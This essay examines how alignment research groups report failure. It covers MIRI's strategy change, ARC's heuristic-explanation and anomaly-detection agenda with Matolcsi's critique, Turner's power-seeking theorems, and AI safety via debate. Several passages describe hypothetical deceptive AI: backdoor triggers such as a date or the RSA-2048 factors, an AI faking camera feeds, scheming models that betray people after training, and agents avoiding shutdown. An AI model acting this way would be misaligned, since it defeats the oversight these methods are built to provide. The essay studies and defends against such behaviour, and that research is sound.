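The overdue post, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), came out twenty-one months later, in January 2024. Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained a change in strategy that had happened during 2023. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. It had also become more hopeful about governments, because after the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had reacted to warnings about AI more sensibly than it expected. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

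Bourgon was candid in general terms, writing that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". He repeated Soares's verdict on the 2017 programme and mentioned the smaller-scale support it had received in 2021 and 2022. He did not say what had come of the rescue attempts, or whether MIRI had worked out which of the three causes was to blame. Two more years of work on the same ideas should have produced some evidence about the cause, even if not a clear answer.

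He also wrote that if an old MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, the organisation should just ditch it and move on. This is a healthy attitude for MIRI, but it is less helpful to people elsewhere who are considering the same strategy and want to know how MIRI found out it was wrong.

In the notes to the update, a contributor who signed as "Lisa" dissented from the overall choice. This was evidently Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) introduced as the manager of its research programme. She accepted that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought that MIRI's greater long-term advantage was in research. She wanted more empirical staff, and technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. According to another note, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humans should not attempt technical alignment at all at their present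 level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

Publishing these notes helped readers because they show that the person managing the research disagreed with the decision to put it second, and that two of the most senior people held a view that would make almost any alignment research look premature. A funder who thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are wrong about human intelligence has reason to discount their pessimism about research. Without the notes, that funder would have seen only a united organisation reporting that the evidence had changed.

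On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of MIRI's donors discuss where to give, several readers of the update praised the humility it took for such an old research group to change course. But one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

In a longer objection on the discussion site LessWrong, one writer thought that someone might still solve alignment within ten years, because only ten or twenty people had ever developed an original approach and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they believed carried light, and did not get past their assumptions until Einstein dropped them. If everyone in a field starts from the same wrong concepts, their failures are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures.

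Soares gave some support for this in 2018, when he wrote that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the 2017 programme either. This suggests that the programme had a lot in common with agent foundations, so it would be a mistake to treat slow progress in both as two independent pieces of evidence about the whole problem. The extent of the overlap is hard to judge from a few paragraphs about Haskell and transparent optimisation.

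The argument about the April Fool's post resumed in the comments on the update. One commenter called the post a misrepresentation, then later apologised for the nasty tone but left the comment up because more readers had agreed with it than disagreed. Another replied that the people they talked to usually thought MIRI was candid, whether or not they liked it. This commenter found the post "needlessly confusing", but did not consider that the same as dishonest.

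In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) described plans for a website, a book and other ways of persuading policymakers and the public that they urgently needed to shut down frontier AI development. Later that year a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that some alignment research was continuing, "though much less than before".

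MIRI's parting with its agent foundations team was not a second failure report. The verdict of December 2020 concerned the programme that began in 2017, and MIRI went on supporting agent foundations for more than three years afterwards. The team kept its size in 2021 and 2022, although MIRI made no effort to expand it. An employee later said the team had been a "slam dunk" at the time and had produced a lot of good research and ideas that others now start from when they discuss agency. Even if that is too generous, an organisation can stop housing a research team because its priorities have changed, so a funder can learn very little about whether agent foundations deserves money from the fact that MIRI no longer employs the team.

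### "Which projects were failures?"

At the end of 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. The opening summary covered the past in one sentence, describing MIRI's work from 2000 to about 2022 as mainly technical research to make it possible to build very capable AI safely. In Bourgon's account from less than two years earlier, the founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, turned to alignment around 2003, and spent roughly 2006 to 2012 mainly on building communities. The fundraising summary left out these changes of direction and the failure of the largest research effort of the later years.

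A participant in the discussion asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the past several years. They suggested that, for any project too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still active. They thought secrecy seemed a poor way to raise money from the public, though it might be reasonable for an organisation that relied on a few large private donors.

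An employee replied that people overestimated the role of secrecy. MIRI had adopted closed research for fear of speeding up AI, but it had a different reason for not publishing exhaustive accounts of its work. It wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one. It was therefore seeking donors who were happy to support that kind of organisation. The employee wrote that donors who wanted to buy a specific, well-understood product should give MIRI less, and that their hesitation was perfectly valid.

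The participant was not satisfied, and pointed out that other charities whose plans change still answered questions about their record. The participant asked which of MIRI's projects had been major successes and how MIRI knew, which had been failures that it considered justified given what it knew at the time, and what the projects showed about the team's ability to carry out future ones.

The best of these questions is the one about justified failures, because it lets an organisation admit a failure without admitting a mistake. The employee, speaking personally, named agent foundations and the organisation's 2025 book as successes. The justified failure was the "right bet" of 2020 and 2021, an ambitious project that had many people working on a speculative idea and produced "(essentially) nothing".

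It is not clear which push this was. Most readers would probably think of the programme that Soares had declared largely failed, which matches in size but not in dates. MIRI's team was at its largest in 2020, but the programme began in 2017 and its leaders had turned away from it by the end of 2020. The rescue attempts and new experiments that followed fit 2021 better, but Bourgon described MIRI's support for research in that period as smaller in scale, which hardly suggests an ambitious project with many people. The employee may have misremembered the dates or meant something that MIRI has never described in public.

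If the employee meant the 2017 programme, the description of its results became harsher in five years, from "largely failed" to "essentially nothing". If the employee meant another project, MIRI had a second large failure that it did not report in any of its strategy updates.

Asked for lessons, the employee said that projects have a chance only when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owns them, and that small, clear projects work out more often than large, vague ones. The employee also said that people at MIRI seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they privately estimate a project's chance of success, meaning that things they consider 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. The employee apologised that these lessons felt rather useless.

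The claim about calibration could be quite useful, because MIRI could prove it without revealing any research. If it had recorded twenty private projects, each with a stated 10% chance of success, about two should have worked. A funder could check the dates, percentages and outcomes without learning what any project was about, and would then have some reason to believe MIRI when it called a failed project the right bet. Without such a record, MIRI could describe almost any failure that way. MIRI was publishing forecasts of its research in early 2018, so the idea would not have been new to it.

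Another participant accused MIRI's leaders of being generally reluctant to admit mistakes. The main example was that, as late as 2015 or 2016, Yudkowsky had supposedly expected symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, to win out over neural networks, and had later changed his mind without explanation. The employee answered that Yudkowsky's argument that AI is dangerous had never depended on which kind of AI came first. In January 2026 the critic found the old Facebook comments on which the accusation was based, realised they had misremembered important details, and added a warning to their own posts. The critic could make this correction because the comments were still available, but people who disagree about why the 2017 programme failed have no comparable record to check.

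### Whether the reasons for secrecy still apply

Soares's reasons for privacy in 2018 were about research in progress that might succeed. They are weaker for a programme that has ended, but they still apply to some extent.

Soares had qualified the argument about speeding up AI. If deep learning was already close to producing AGI, he wrote, MIRI's results were unlikely to influence how people built it, so releasing them was less dangerous. He didn't want to rely on this because people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left. By autumn 2023 they disagreed less, and a poll of most of MIRI's researchers found a median forecast of nine years until AGI. By Soares's own reasoning, this weakened the case for keeping the old results secret. The programme's failure weakens it further, since a method that did not work is less likely to help anyone build a more powerful system. MIRI could fairly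 answer that a failed programme may still contain one idea that works, and that nobody can be sure which one.

The argument that privacy helps researchers think freely has held up better. Researchers at the closed retreats relaxed because they knew nothing would be shared outside the group without a lengthy process and everyone's active support. If MIRI later published their notes because the project had failed, the next group would have reason to doubt the same assurance. Some of the people whose consent MIRI would need have also changed jobs.

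Writing up a failed programme also takes time, and MIRI believed that time was short. But in 2021 and 2022 it found time to publish a great deal about its general outlook and why it was pessimistic about the field, including long records of its leaders' conversations with other researchers. It chose to spend little time explaining what had happened to its own largest project.

None of these considerations rules out showing the work to a few people. In 2018 Soares listed being able to decide later whom to tell as an advantage of MIRI's policy, and he mentioned other closed safety research groups as one possibility. One trusted outsider with access to the code and notes might have been able to say whether execution, difficulty or theory most likely caused the failure.

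## Researchers who withdrew from or qualified their own work

MIRI's largest programme failed in private, whereas ARC's plan is public, and ARC published David Matolcsi's objections to it on its own website. Some of the people who stayed at ARC have answered him. Outsiders can therefore compare his objections with what ARC has achieved since.

### ARC's plan

ARC worries that an AI could pass every test of its behaviour and still behave badly once it is in use. ARC therefore wants to work out, from the calculations inside the network, why the AI behaves well and whether that reason will still hold in new situations.

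A *heuristic explanation* is ARC's proposed formal counterpart to a proof. It gives the reason something is true without ruling out every way it could be false. The usual example concerns twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability roughly 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability roughly 1/(ln n)². The sum of this probability over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many twin primes. Mathematicians find this argument convincing, although it isn't a proof.

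ARC believes that every surprising mathematical truth has an explanation of this kind, and that the explanation is not much longer than the statement. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. A neural network is a very large piece of arithmetic, so if the principle holds, anything surprising the network does should have an explanation of manageable size.

In the version of the plan that Matolcsi worked on, a second program would search for the explanation while the developer trained the network. The search would adjust the explanation to improve a score for its quality, much as gradient descent adjusts the network. The result might be as large and incomprehensible as the network. Other algorithms, rather than people, would use it for two tasks.

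One task is to estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose a developer has a program that recognises catastrophic actions, and enough computing power to run the AI on 10,000 inputs. If none of those runs ends in catastrophe, the true rate could still be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. The difference matters because a rare failure can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

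An explanation could make the estimate take much less compute. In *competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report, ARC's Eric Neyman imagined a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each met by one input in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, and a developer who only sampled inputs would need about 10¹⁸ of them to estimate that. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in total. The developer could then train the AI to lower the estimate without having seen the catastrophe happen.

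The other task is to notice when a model behaves as usual for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced this idea with the example of an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. On every earlier occasion, the cameras showed the diamond because it was in the vault. If the AI stole the diamond and tampered with the cameras, they would show the same picture, but that explanation would no longer fit what the network was doing, and a detector could flag the change.

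### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi's biggest doubt was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training data. The full explanation involves American politics, and the network doesn't contain it. Anyone explaining the network has to take some patterns of this kind, which ARC calls *empirical regularities*, as given. But if they can take any pattern as given, they can also take it as given that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, and then the explanation is no use for finding deception.

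ARC planned to have a scoring rule draw this line rather than draw it by hand. The search would have limited compute, and a good enough rule would direct that compute to whatever could hide deception. Matolcsi did not see how anyone could write such a rule. For example, a network might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects the two. A rule that rewards deep explanations would direct the search toward rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the network never used, and the search might run out of compute before it reached anything dangerous.

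Things outside the network cause similar trouble. If an AI solves problems with the help of a calculator, a search engine or a human assistant, an explanation of its success has to cover those too. ARC's usual answer was that the explanation only had to know as much as the model knows. Matolcsi never found out what this meant. In *Low Probability Estimation*, the third of his posts, he began to explain the idea, broke off, and admitted that he had been "regurgitating half-remembered words". He may have missed something that his colleagues understood, or the phrase may not yet have had a settled meaning. Either way, it is a bad sign that someone could work on the theory full-time for over a year without being able to tell which was true.

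Much of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last months there relied on the simplifying assumption that there was a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one. The team hoped to match up parts of the two, so that a detector could tell when the fast model was about to give a different answer from the slow one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, his second post, tests this idea on chess. The slow model searches every possible continuation of the game, and the fast one is a strong chess network. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi could not imagine which part of the network would correspond to which part of the exhaustive search.

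It is hard to define an unusual reason without a trusted model for comparison. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which is new to the AI, and the AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm. The cameras then show a diamond for a new reason, but nothing is wrong. Matolcsi expected false alarms like this all the time, perhaps whenever a robber brought a new type of drill. His colleagues thought that only more outlandish events would cause them. He also worried that a detector might miss a real betrayal, because a scheming AI behaves well in training to gain power later and eventually betrays people for the same reason.

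ARC's proposed solution relied on half-finished tampering leaving traces. If you remove half the steps from an honest defence of the diamond, the robber may get it, but all the cameras will show that it has gone. But if you remove half the steps from a plan to fake the pictures, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw problems with it. An honest AI that protects the cameras from a robber trying to fake them would fail the test, because removing half its steps would leave half the cameras unprotected. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no fix for it. Matolcsi also couldn't see what the test had to do with heuristic explanations.

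He objected to estimating rare failures partly because the estimates depend on facts about the world and partly because of the results so far. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only when a prompt has three rare properties, each of which appears in two out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about eight times in a trillion. If they tend to occur together in real prompts, the true figure could be far higher, and analyzing the network will not reveal this unless the network has learned it.

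A scheming AI could also choose a signal that no realistic estimate would detect. In an old example from Christiano, the AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. A developer who doesn't know the factors can only give them an astronomically small probability of appearing in a prompt, so the estimated risk is also astronomically small, and training against it is unlikely to change the AI's plan.

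*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several estimation methods on easier cases, and even there the one inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, an existing method that deliberately tries inputs more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having done so. Matolcsi told a reader that this was a negative result for the agenda, though early and not conclusive. Hilton is ARC's vice-president of research, so ARC had published evidence against its own method that anyone could check.

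Matolcsi was also unsure about the no-coincidence principle itself. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but the team could not find a simple reason why it should be. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that it was false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed, which Matolcsi called an awkward thing to have at the foundation of an alignment agenda.

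Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about 0%, and understood his former colleagues to put it at 10 to 20%. He was nervous about his number, but explained that if he raised it merely for fear of being overconfident, the stakes were so high that he would have to go back to ARC. This makes sense as a way to decide what to do with his own career. A funder should be careful with the figure, though, because he deliberately left out the possibility that he was wrong and said he did not fully understand the plan.

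He was more hopeful about by-products, and thought there was a decent chance that the research would produce a neat practical technique. He asked readers not to think less of ARC than of other interpretability researchers if that was all it achieved. In his view, most of those researchers had no plan for solving alignment, and ARC deserved some credit for having one that could fail.

### The replies in 2025

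A colleague who was still at ARC replied that the posts described the plan and the usual objections well. The colleague thought the best case for the research rested on the more modest goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments far enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks. In the colleague's view, such a framework would probably be useful for something even if rare-failure estimation and anomaly detection did not work out as planned.

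Matolcsi answered that the modest goal had the same problem, because realistic networks learn from real data, so any explanation of them must deal with empirical regularities. He asked for an example of a useful application that avoided the issue. After discussing it with others, the colleague replied that Matolcsi was "basically right". They had found only one candidate, in which both the inputs and the catastrophe have exact mathematical definitions, and did not find it especially compelling. The colleague still wanted to work out heuristic explanations first, because that would make the other problem more concrete, but now thought that ARC should give both some attention in parallel.

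Few exchanges about a conceptual agenda get this far. This one did because Matolcsi asked for an application with a specific property, which his colleague could look for and fail to find. A more general complaint about the agenda's ambition would not have led to this. The colleague agreed that explaining everything in a network was incredibly daunting, but still thought it was worth trying.

The critic who later published an "I was wrong" post at first concluded that ARC was mixing up two unrelated things, statistical reasoning and logical proof, and calling the mixture a theory. After talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the critic decided that ARC had identified a real class of questions in which the two belong together. These questions are about all the possible reasons why a program behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely for a random program. Some answers are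 proofs and others are statistical. The critic kept several objections from logic and cryptography, including that some programs have properties nobody can detect without a secret key.

### Competing with sampling

By the end of 2025, ARC had changed what it was trying to prove. Its new, more specific goal was to predict a network's average output from its internals at least as well as someone could by running the network on random inputs. Neyman reported the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress he had seen since he first interned at ARC in 2022, and attributed most of it to the new goal.

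Anyone who averages a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs will have an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC's *matching sampling principle* states that, for every type of network, some estimator G can do as well in about the same computing time:

E[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E[Var(c)]

Here θ is the network's weights and π is an explanation of their structure, which must not be much longer than the weights. The variable c is a randomly chosen question about the network, μ(c) is the true answer, and Var(c) is the variance of the output on that question. Both averages are over c. The question is random to prevent cheating, since in an earlier version the explanation could have stated the one answer that G had to give.

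The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a property ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it must never assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a function of n bits gives zero on average, but the estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets a one every time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is one. A mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for large n, until somebody gave it a reason to expect ones elsewhere. This strictness should make the method useful against an AI that behaves well only on the inputs people happen to try.

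ARC then proved the principle for some simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network in which each layer feeds into the next. The algorithm uses the known distribution of the inputs to work out summary statistics for the first layer, such as averages, variances and more complicated correlations. It then uses these to estimate the same statistics for the second layer, and so on up to the output. The proof applies on average over random weights, as the layers become infinitely wide.

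These networks are untrained and have random weights, so they contain no learned structure to explain, and π can be empty. In 2025 Neyman also reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. According to AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with ARC to improve the estimators, the new methods beat sampling in wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. ARC announced prizes of at least $100,000 for the later rounds.

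### Which obstacles remain

In 2026 a commenter who was "back at ARC" returned to Matolcsi's first post and wrote that many of his questions now had much clearer answers. The commenter was almost certainly Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and is its executive director again after a period in government. *Returning to ARC* separates "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" in nearly the same words as the comment.

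The comment's main answer is that ARC has dropped the idea that some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth about nine pawns, must count as brute regularities. Christiano had worried that one could then also accept as a brute regularity that a model tells the truth. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, and allows brute facts only about data from the outside world. For example, it should be able to predict how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games.

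Christiano also thought that the problem of dividing up a search budget had mostly gone away. ARC now imagines a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. The estimator handles unimportant details by computing for longer. Part of the problem remains, because ARC must still choose which facts about the outside world to model, and it hopes to learn roughly the same facts as the AI does. Christiano conceded that the changes made the agenda look much more ambitious and moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi, the best-informed critic, thanked him but has not assessed the new version, saying he was no longer close enough to the work to engage.

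One of Matolcsi's complaints was that the team had nothing close to a working algorithm and did not even know what one would look like. ARC now has an algorithm for random networks, along with a proof and a standard that others can try to beat. However, this does not overturn Wu and Hilton's finding that their methods lost to importance sampling on rare outputs of trained language models. The new algorithm beats ordinary sampling at estimating the average output of an untrained network.

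Empirical regularities remain unaddressed, since an untrained network has not seen any data. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by the researcher Mike Winer, at least gives a principled reason for treating the network and the world differently. Training has heavily optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world in this way. Ordinary sampling is therefore safe for learning what users tend to ask, but not what the network will do. Winer added that ARC had spent very little time on the details.

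He was just as open about learned structure, the step that would take ARC from random networks to trained ones. He wrote that the team did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find good small examples would be a huge red flag. ARC has published some candidates in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while a leading language model may have trillions. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that explaining these networks would be a huge milestone and that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest ones.

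Anomaly detection has fared worst. Winer wrote that he had no idea how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC did either. He said it was mostly on hold, though many colleagues remained optimistic. This supports much of Matolcsi's second post and makes it more likely that the plan itself caused his trouble understanding parts of it.

One of Matolcsi's smaller worries has become more serious. He had asked what would happen if ARC finished its tools while an AI company was still building on a model it had trained years before. ARC would have missed the training, which he thought could be fatal to the plan. Winer now argues that ARC probably has to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code except what it does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, analyzing them after training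 would not help, so ARC would have to record the structure as it forms.

ARC has therefore shelved or replaced several parts of the agenda that Matolcsi attacked, but has kept its central bet that good explanations exist and that finding them isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks it very likely that they exist, but puts the odds that finding them isn't much harder than training at less than even. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. That is the low end of the range Matolcsi attributed to the team, so a year of unusually fast progress does not seem to have made ARC's leader more confident than his colleagues were before it. Lakatos would probably have called the programme progressive for now, because the new principle has since led ARC to new theorems, but he would also have wanted the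 programme to succeed on a trained network fairly soon.

### Turner's theorems about power

Alex Turner's case is different because the mathematics worked. The main paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), written with several colleagues, is about an agent that moves between states of a simple environment and collects a reward that depends on the state. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the agent as much reward as possible. The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could expect to collect starting from that state, averaged over many reward functions.

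The central argument rests on counting reward functions. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single final state, in which somebody has switched the agent off. The other leads to a room from which it can reach any of three final states. The agent is patient and cares only about where it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, each giving a different reward function. In 18 of these, or three-quarters, the highest reward is behind the second door, so the optimal policy avoids being switched off. The theorems extend this to any environment with a similar symmetry, where one choice leaves the agent with a copy of all the options it would have had after the other choice, plus additional ones.

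None of this depends on the agent's goal, which is why people concerned about AI found the result striking. It seemed to give a mathematical proof of the informal argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.

Turner came to see the assumption of an optimal policy as unrealistic. Reward helps determine how each training step changes a network, but training doesn't produce the policy that best maximises that reward. A system rewarded for finishing a task may end up with habits or goals that have little to do with reward itself. In that case, a theorem about what maximises most reward functions doesn't imply much about the trained system. The theorem also counts all the reward functions in a family equally, although developers don't pick theirs at random.

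Besides the note on his 2019 blog post, Turner added disclaimers to the published paper, and he keeps a public page of claims he now considers mistaken. The disclaimers in the paper help more than a correction on a forum would, because people who cite a paper often read only the paper. Making these corrections must have been unpleasant, since the work had been a large part of his doctoral research and other people were using it to argue for a conclusion that many of his colleagues believed.

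He did not reject all of the work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* if changing the setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the example with two doors, suppose that for every setting that sends the agent to the switched-off state, three corresponding settings send it to the other final states. Then at least three times as many settings lead through the second door. This holds for agents that look only for a good enough outcome, and for agents that choose better outcomes more often than worse ones.

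The later paper keeps the counting argument but drops the claim about what AI systems are trying to maximise. It leaves open whether real training processes are retargetable in the relevant way, which researchers would have to show for each process. Turner later wrote that he still stood by this paper but sometimes fantasised about retracting the one on optimal policies. He also complained that people cited even the later results as if they had settled the question for real training.

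Turner kept working on alignment, studying first how training shapes what a network comes to value and then how to steer language models by directly changing their internal activity. His withdrawal was therefore precise enough that someone building on his work can tell which theorem to use, which interpretation to avoid and what remains to be shown.

### Ending an agenda and leaving the field

The research nonprofit Ought gave up a method but kept the purpose behind it. It studied *factored cognition*, the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into small ones, each given to someone who sees only that piece. If this worked, people might be able to supervise an AI whose work was too complicated for any one of them to check. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants judged arguments about film reviews, each seeing a single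 step without the review or the other steps. They caught some of the bad arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle, even for short arguments.

Ought published its 2020 report as a progress report and suggested improvements. It then moved from human participants to language models and built Elicit, a research assistant that later became a separate company. Splitting up tasks remained part of the work, so the switch doesn't show that factored cognition is impossible. A researcher who wanted to repeat the experiments with people would still learn from the report that disagreement about single steps is the problem to fix.

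Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, left the field without claiming that any theory had failed. *I'm leaving AI alignment – you better stay* (2020) describes his four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher and what he thought he had done wrong. He wrote that people had treated him well, that only he should have acted differently, and that readers should not follow him out of the field. His account is useful to anyone considering working alone and to funders who support such people. But it contains no evidence against the questions he was working on, so a funder would be wrong to count his departure as a failed agenda.

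Matolcsi left ARC because he no longer believed in its plan. By the time he published his posts, he had taken a job at the European AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI policy.

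## Writing a failure report that others can check and use

Turner's readers could tell exactly what he had withdrawn, whereas Soares's readers learned little beyond the fact that MIRI's leaders had lost hope. Someone who took no part in the work needs seven things from a failure report, most of which fit in a sentence or two:

1. The original aim, in the words the researchers used at the start. People who restate an aim at the end tend to move it towards whatever they achieved, and a reader who sees only the later version can't tell.
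2. What the researchers tried, including ideas they dropped early. If they leave these out, the next team will probably start with the same ones.
3. The point where the work broke, such as a counterexample or a step that nobody could prove. Other researchers can attack this part. Without it, readers have to accept or reject the verdict according to how much they trust the author.
4. The likely cause, and how confident the author is about it. Otherwise readers can't judge whether a better team might succeed. "Probably the theory, perhaps 60%" is much more useful than silence.
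5. What survives. If the author doesn't say, some readers will discard a sound lemma along with the agenda, and others will go on citing a dead one.
6. The time and money spent. Without these figures, readers can't tell how thoroughly anyone tested the idea.
7. What would justify trying again. A failure often depends on some limit of its time, and if the author doesn't name the limit, nobody will notice when it disappears.

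Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on AI debate has nearly all of these, and other researchers have been working on the obstacle it describes since.

### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The AIs learn by playing this game against each other.

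The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down. Suppose one AI has written a large change to a program and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it. The second objects to one step, where the code calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is running, and a person can check that in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

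Irving and his co-authors also proved a theorem that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real AIs to have that, but the hope was that they would understand a huge argument well enough to pick out the part that mattered.

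Barnes and Christiano tested this with people in both roles, mostly on physics questions. They stated a precise aim, which was for the debate to favour the right answer whenever a model can efficiently find it, using a manageable number of human judgements. They also listed the problems they had met and how they had changed the rules in response. For example, some dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant, so the new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had gone since. Others kept returning to the same question, so the rules made them give up part of their score to choose the next topic.

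They called the remaining problem obfuscated arguments. Their simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048, the 617-digit number in Christiano's older example, has any prime factors. The honest debater can prove that it does, because fast tests can detect such numbers without finding the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. One of the two claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range again, so nearly every claim the judge could check is true.

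The opponent can object to the honest debater's long proof in the same way, by saying that it must contain a mistake without being able to point to one. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it has a hidden flaw.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type, so they did not think this example would defeat debate. They were more worried by a general method for defending a wrong answer. The debater chooses a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, asserts it, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater has asserted many false premises that sound reasonable, and doesn't know which ones are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this method worked for every physics question they had studied.

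They called their earlier hope "overly optimistic" and explained which part of it still held. A judge can still trust an argument if checking steps at random would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it can survive a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions could not be justified this way. To go further, somebody would have to find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or a reason to trust what models learn from data without checking each case. They credited colleagues who had raised the general difficulty years earlier, and claimed as new only that people could construct arguments with hard-to-find flaws so often in ordinary language. The one clear gap is that the main text doesn't give the cost in hours or money.

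### What others did with the obstacle

The problem was so specific that a theorist who had never watched a debate could work on it. A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. This works, but it loses the narrowing down that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the step-by-step narrowing but changed the second debater's task. The first AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The second AI, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims for the next round and says whether the estimate was too high, too low or about right. The prover earns a reward if it gets the direction right, and the reward is larger the further off the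 estimate was. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimates.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average gain from dishonesty close to zero while using only moderately more computation. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so that number has to stay small.

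For an honest prover to win, two conditions have to hold. The prover must know the right answer to every claim it makes, and its argument must be *stable*. Let z be the correct answers to the smaller claims, M(z) the conclusion that follows from them, and z′ a version of the answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is stable with constant ρ if, for every ε and every such z′,

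P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · ε

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has 99 steps and needs every one, a single mistake overturns it, so ρ is 99.

This requirement is the main limitation, because many correct arguments, such as mathematical proofs, are not stable, and the protocol rejects them along with the dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check the mathematical parts of an argument, with debate used for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. One of the people behind the 2020 report admired the mathematics but did not think it solved the original examples. The original problem was to tell a delicate honest argument from a dishonest one, and a judge could always have stayed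 safe by ignoring both.

The first version of the 2025 paper also had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, fixed it and became co-authors. They could find and fix it because the paper included the definition and proof.

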